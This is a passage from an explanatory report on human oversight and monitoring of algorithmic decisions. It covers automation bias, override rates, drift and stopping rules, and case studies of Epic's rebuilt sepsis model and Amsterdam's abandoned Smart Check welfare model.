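Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and job status. This gain is useful but small compared with the effect of the recommendations.

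### When people and machines do better together

Some human-AI combinations do improve on people working alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding an explanation brought it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

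A person working with an AI can do better than the same person working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can tell which advice to ignore.

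A sensible division of work between people and software can also help. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, radiologists examined every mammogram, but software sorted the scans by risk so that most needed one radiologist and only the riskiest needed two. In early results, radiologists found 20% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

Warnings may work better when they concern the case at hand. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors were also told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial can't show which part of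 the warning helped. Its errors were also planted, and the other models may catch such errors more easily than the natural mistakes that different models often share.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, since reviewers often fail to recognise an algorithm's mistakes. The policies may also do harm, because an agency can present its reviewer as the safeguard for a tool it should have rejected, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

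Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the glitch that gave some families in Allegheny County wrong scores. They found that hotline workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the glitch. The workers had details from the call as well as the score, whereas Michigan's staff often had only the averaged wages.

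Human review can also do more than catch errors. For example, someone accused of fraud may want to explain the circumstances to an official who can show mercy. Experiments on accuracy don't measure this benefit, and reviewers can provide it only if they have both time and authority.

Green's alternative also has weaknesses. Institutions can fail as badly as individuals, as Australia's Ombudsman did when it accepted a false account of Robodebt, and a small agency may struggle to run proper experiments. But Green seems right to demand, above all, that an agency that counts human review as a safeguard test it like any other part of the system.

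### Conditions for a useful review

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose a benefits office receives 400 fraud flags a day and has four reviewers with six hours each. That allows 3.6 minutes per case. If comparing a claim with the payslips takes 15 minutes, the office can properly review only 96 cases a day. It should raise the flagging threshold, hire more reviewers or leave the remaining cases undecided. In the hiring experiment, people had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés.

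Reviewers also need information the system didn't use. A Michigan investigator needed actual weekly wages, which employers often failed to supply. A reviewer who can't get such evidence should be able to close the case. Evidence the system helped produce isn't independent, as the wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches showed.

A right to override is of little use if using it is impractical or risky, as the nH Predict plaintiffs allege it was. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override the scheduling software. It adds that hospitals often don't tell nurses who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Reviewers should therefore have an override button with a short space for reasons, and managers shouldn't set targets for agreement with the machine.

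Planting known errors in reviewers' work directly tests their vigilance. Airports show security screeners fake images of weapons among the real bags. The benefits office could mix 50 false fraud findings about invented claimants into a month's work and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. If the system makes 300 real errors a month and reviewers catch them at the same rate, about 90 will get through.

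Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the office must remove them before they trigger a letter or a payment. Staff should know that the tests exist but not which cases are fake. The office should keep the number of planted errors low, because people look harder when errors are common, and the test would then overstate how well they normally catch them.

### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations track how often staff overrule a system because the number is easy to collect. It says little on its own. Here are four invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations:

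| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Right advice overruled | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 184 |
| C | 200 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 200 | 18 | 182 | 184 |

Offices A and B both override 2% of recommendations. Office A has a good tool and alert staff, while office B's staff accept almost anything. Offices C and D both override 20%, but the overrides prevent most of the harm in office C and cause nearly all of it in office D.

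To tell these offices apart, someone has to re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include accepted recommendations, since office B's errors are among them. Each office should also compare override rates across groups of claimants, since an overall rate can hide a racial gap like the one in Kentucky's bail decisions.

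A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. A fall from 12% to 3% in a month might follow an improvement to the model, but it might also follow a new productivity target.

### Monitoring after launch

The office needs weekly figures to see whether the system as a whole is getting worse, because a log that lets someone reconstruct a single decision doesn't show this. The figures should include missing inputs, the spread of scores, the share of people flagged, reviewers' time, appeals and returned letters. Michigan kept sending letters to addresses after earlier ones had come back, and federal reviewers found that it didn't monitor undeliverable email.

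Monitoring needs both automatic alerts and human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that an office that sets too many alerts may ignore them, because someone has to check each one.

Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. It is hard to detect when outcomes take months or years to arrive, as they do in hiring and criminal justice. Until then, an office can watch the scores. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of people in each score band now with the share at launch:

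index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 70% of people scored low, 20% medium and 10% high at launch, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The index is about 0.05, which is a minor change under a common rule of thumb (anything below 0.1), yet the high-risk group has grown by half. If a high score can stop someone's benefits, the office should set a separate limit on the size of that group.

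Scores can also stay the same while more of them become wrong, for example after a new law changes who is entitled to benefits. The best protection is to have experts decide a random sample of new cases each week, without waiting for the final outcomes.

When outcomes arrive, the office should compare cases of the same age. Suppose appeals eventually overturn 40% of fraud findings, but only 5% within 30 days. A chart of last month's findings would show a reversal rate of about 5%, making them seem more accurate than they are. The office can avoid this mistake by comparing the reversal rates of each month's findings 30 days after the decision and again at 180 days.

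### Complaints as a signal

Complaints can arrive long before formal outcomes. In July 2015, weeks before Michigan stopped its automatic decisions, advocates were already objecting to the lack of human oversight (Kruth, 2015, *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*). George Patterson, one of the accused, had kept 10 to 15 years of paperwork. Most people don't keep such records, which makes a false accusation much harder to fight.

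A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working when people don't know what has happened to them. Several of the *Cahoo* plaintiffs said they learned of the findings only when the agency took a tax refund or demanded payment. The office can telephone a small random sample of affected people and ask whether they received and understood the notice.

One well-explained complaint can justify a wide search. If a claimant shows that the software averaged wages over weeks without work, every finding that used the same formula is suspect. The office should then search for all of them, which Robodebt's managers failed to do.

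### A stopping rule

Staff who have invested in a system can usually find a reason to wait for more data. They are less able to do so if they agreed before launch what would make them stop. Here is a rule for the invented benefits office:

Each week, specialists re-decide 100 randomly chosen fraud findings before the office collects any money. If they find eight or more to be wrong, the head of claims stops all automated findings that day.

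The office hopes for an error rate of 2%. The rule would behave as follows:

| True share of wrong findings | Chance of a stop in a given week | Chance of a stop within eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 13% | 67% |
| 10% | 79% | Over 99.9% |

If a system's true error rate is 2%, a limit of six errors gives about a 56% chance of at least one needless stop in a year, compared with about 5% under the limit of eight. Managers who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore the limit. However, the higher limit means a slow response when the error rate is 5%, so an office that can't accept that delay should check more cases each week.

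Some events, such as the discovery that a formula breaks the law, should stop the system the first time they occur. The head of claims needs a deputy who can act during holidays, and neither should have a bonus that depends on the system's savings. The office also has to keep enough trained staff to work without the software, or it won't be able to stop using it.

Stopping a system has to cover the decisions it has already made. Michigan turned off automatic findings in August 2015 but was still taking part of one plaintiff's wages in July 2016, and it didn't finish reviewing the old cases until August 2017. The benefits office should suspend collection on every finding that might share the fault, and write to the people affected. Someone other than the head of claims should approve the restart, after seeing the repaired system pass a test on new cases.

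## Two systems rebuilt to avoid known failures

Organisations that repair a failed system rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge the repair. The evidence is unusually good for two systems. Epic Systems, an American health software company, rebuilt its sepsis model after researchers showed that it missed most cases. Amsterdam designed a welfare model with earlier Dutch failures in mind, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it.

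### Why Epic's first model failed

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want software that warns them of sepsis early. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's records system, and Epic released a sepsis model for that system in 2018. The model calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold chosen by the hospital.

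Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

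In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the gap on how Epic defined sepsis. Epic trained the model to find cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, but billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. If a doctor suspected sepsis at noon and ordered antibiotics at one o'clock, an alert at 12:55 would count as a successful prediction. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised might count as healthy. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

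Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" set-up (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). According to Epic, the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The threshold should depend on who responds, but raising it would have caused the model to miss even more cases, and the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC.

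Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and were flagged by the model, but had not received antibiotics promptly. Finding them could be worth a lot of work, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the model could warn clinicians of sepsis they didn't already suspect. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

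| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, another of the researchers, suggests that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". For example, the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat a patient could raise the score.

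That probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy, because records also contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop more than half the size of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model. Early prediction seems to be hard even for a model that doesn't use doctors' orders.

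### What version 2 changed

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. Most importantly, Epic trained it to predict sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. Patients meet this definition if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics at around the same time, and a standard score of organ function worsens by at least two points. An Epic spokesperson said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose the definition.

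Sepsis-3 improves on billing codes, but it still depends on what clinicians do. If nobody suspects an infection, the patient gets no culture or antibiotics, and the case isn't recorded as sepsis. A model trained on such data could learn to overlook the patients who most need a warning.

Version 2 also replaces the first version's fixed-weight sum of inputs with many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. This makes it easier for the model to learn how inputs interact, for example that a fast pulse matters more when the patient also has a fever.

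Finally, hospitals can train version 2 on their own past patients. The first version used the same weights everywhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions.

### Whether version 2 works better

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. Each system had trained the model on its own data, and the researchers chose the threshold for each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

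| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients, which allowed a fair comparison. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site. These figures aren't comparable with the 2021 results because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

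Epic also seems to have largely answered the criticism about timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

A silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, had more mixed results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy before treatment. But counting only predictions made before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still much better than chance. The drop may partly reflect a change in the mix of patients, since a separate measure of precision rose.

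The choice of definition still affects the results. In the same trial, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A vendor could therefore make its model look better by choosing a different definition.

False alarms remain a serious problem. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after each one. This reduces interruptions but may also hide useful warnings. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local training and found that silencing alerts lowered its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53 when they judged each prediction separately. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress the alert that would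 have come just before sepsis began.

Hospitals can't simply copy one another's thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse in the large referral hospitals, whose patients had more complex conditions.

On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, so it gave a usable warning for only 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that an alert would have added little, but a hospital that relies on the model needs to know that it doesn't cover them.

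We don't yet know whether version 2 saves lives. Neither the four-system study nor the silent trial measured patients' outcomes. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study that suggests alerts from Epic's model help. In that before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis may record more mild cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, recording another 50 who would have recovered anyway lowers the death rate to 13%, even though the same number of patients die.

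Evidence on other alert systems is somewhat encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. That makes a benefit from Epic's new model plausible, but a hospital would still need to measure it.

Many hospitals haven't received the improvement. By August 2025, nearly three years after the release of version 2, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

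### The failures that preceded Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn mainly from others' failures. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

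Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model ranked people on details such as their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city suspended the model after the newsroom's investigation.

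Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The Rotterdam investigation appeared in 2023, too late to influence most of the design. But Amsterdam could learn from the childcare scandal and from its experience with a scorecard that treated gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first check, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

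The model used 15 pieces of information, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with obvious substitutes for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, staff would check every flag and a person would make the final decision.

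These precautions addressed several complaints about earlier systems, but the training data had more basic problems. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as worth doing or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation, so they could carry investigators' biases into the model.

The data also contained far too many suspicious cases. Investigators had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. A rough calculation shows why that threshold would be too low in practice:

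1. If half the training cases were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1.
2. If only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, the starting odds are 7 ÷ 93, or 0.075, instead of 1.
3. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, which is a probability of 9%.

A person who just crossed the threshold might have had only a 9% chance of needing an investigation. This estimate assumes that the base rate was the only difference between the two groups and caseworkers flagged the right number of people. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but the mismatch is large enough to matter.

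### What the fairness measures showed

Amsterdam's chosen measure of fairness was the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with three others, using results from the original model:

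| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The size of the problem also depends on the measure. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but by the false positive rate they were 70% more likely.

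The measures conflict because the base rates differ, as they did with COMPAS. The published figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labeled worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants.

Even complete success on the city's measure would have left a gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants in the same position. An innocent applicant might reasonably care more about that gap than about the city's measure.

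### The first test and the repair

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, but the results had no consequences for applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before automating a task. Their bias ran in a different direction from the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups.

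The data scientists reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose the records mark 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating, and 45 of 100 Western applicants. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, both sets add up to 50, and the non-Western group is evenly split. Similar weights can do the same for the Western group. The model is then less likely to treat clues about someone's background as signs of a problem.

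On the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap had grown too. The city hadn't checked how the model treated parents, although Rotterdam's model had been criticised for this.

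### What happened in the pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had hoped to reduce investigations, but they increased, and the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

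The training data can explain the extra investigations, and a higher threshold might have prevented them. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a pattern in the old data that was weaker among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes equally. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

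It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot. If it did, the city had to rely on results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

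The Algorithm Register lists the system as "out of use", but the entry still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff do. Another city that found the entry could easily copy the design without learning that the live results contradicted both claims.

### The lessons people drew

The project team thought the work should continue despite the results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. This was reasonable if the aim was to find out why the bias had reversed. But the city could have continued testing without letting the model's output affect applicants, and it had no guarantee that another correction would work better than the first.

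Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, thought it might have been a mistake to start with such a complicated system, and said of using AI to judge welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada. We're not going to do that anymore."

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. The model was also meant to find honest mistakes, so the 3% figure understates how many cases it was looking for. The council's objection to scoring everyone still applies, since most applicants would gain nothing from it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, wanted the city to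 concentrate on problems such as the rising cost of living and the constant paperwork that recipients face.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, objected to the idea that engineers could build fairness into such a system. Before the pilot, de Zwart warned that reweighting by nationality might leave other groups exposed, such as migrant women. The results for parents support the general point, although they concern a different group. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, since an error there might only send someone an unnecessary letter.

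Researchers disagreed about what the city should have done. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that a model trained on past investigations would reproduce past biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than they do human caseworkers, and argued that progress would require trial and error. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University stressed that such systems work only if people accept them.

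Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the technical checks had obscured political questions, such as when the city should profile people at all. Council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. IJmker also recalled a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping it, the city was also choosing to return to biased caseworkers. He is right that the city's own tests gave it a reason to improve the old process. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but postponed it several times.

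### Comparing the two attempts

| | Epic's version 2 | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons applied | Use a clinical definition and train on local patients | Leave out sensitive data, test for bias and run a pilot |
| Problems left in the design | The definition still depends on doctors' suspicions | Subjective labels and too many suspicious cases in the training data |
| Problems found in use | Thresholds differ widely, and some patients have no usable early score | The bias reversed and investigations rose |
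| Result | Better predictions, but unknown effects on patients | The city stopped |

Epic had an advantage because its critics had tested its own model and explained how it failed, so it could replace the billing-based target and check whether predictions improved. Amsterdam knew what harm it wanted to avoid, but it could learn less from the earlier scandals about how its own model might cause that harm. Most of its precautions concerned the inputs and the balance of errors between groups. None of them could make the labels reliable, and both the model and the bias tests depended on them.

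Unlike Amsterdam's test, running Epic's old model silently beside the new one gave a direct comparison on the same patients. Amsterdam could have similarly run the reweighted model on several months of new applications while caseworkers continued to make the decisions. That would probably have revealed the reversed bias and the extra flags without exposing any applicant to a needless investigation.

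Even so, Amsterdam's officials handled failure much better than those behind Robodebt. They measured the errors, stopped the pilot after about 1,600 applications and let journalists examine the model. Their most useful precaution may have been keeping the pilot small enough that they could still admit it had failed.

In Epic's case, by contrast, a better model exists, but many hospitals haven't adopted it. A hospital still using version 1 could run version 2 silently for a few months, set a threshold from its own results, and then decide whether to switch.
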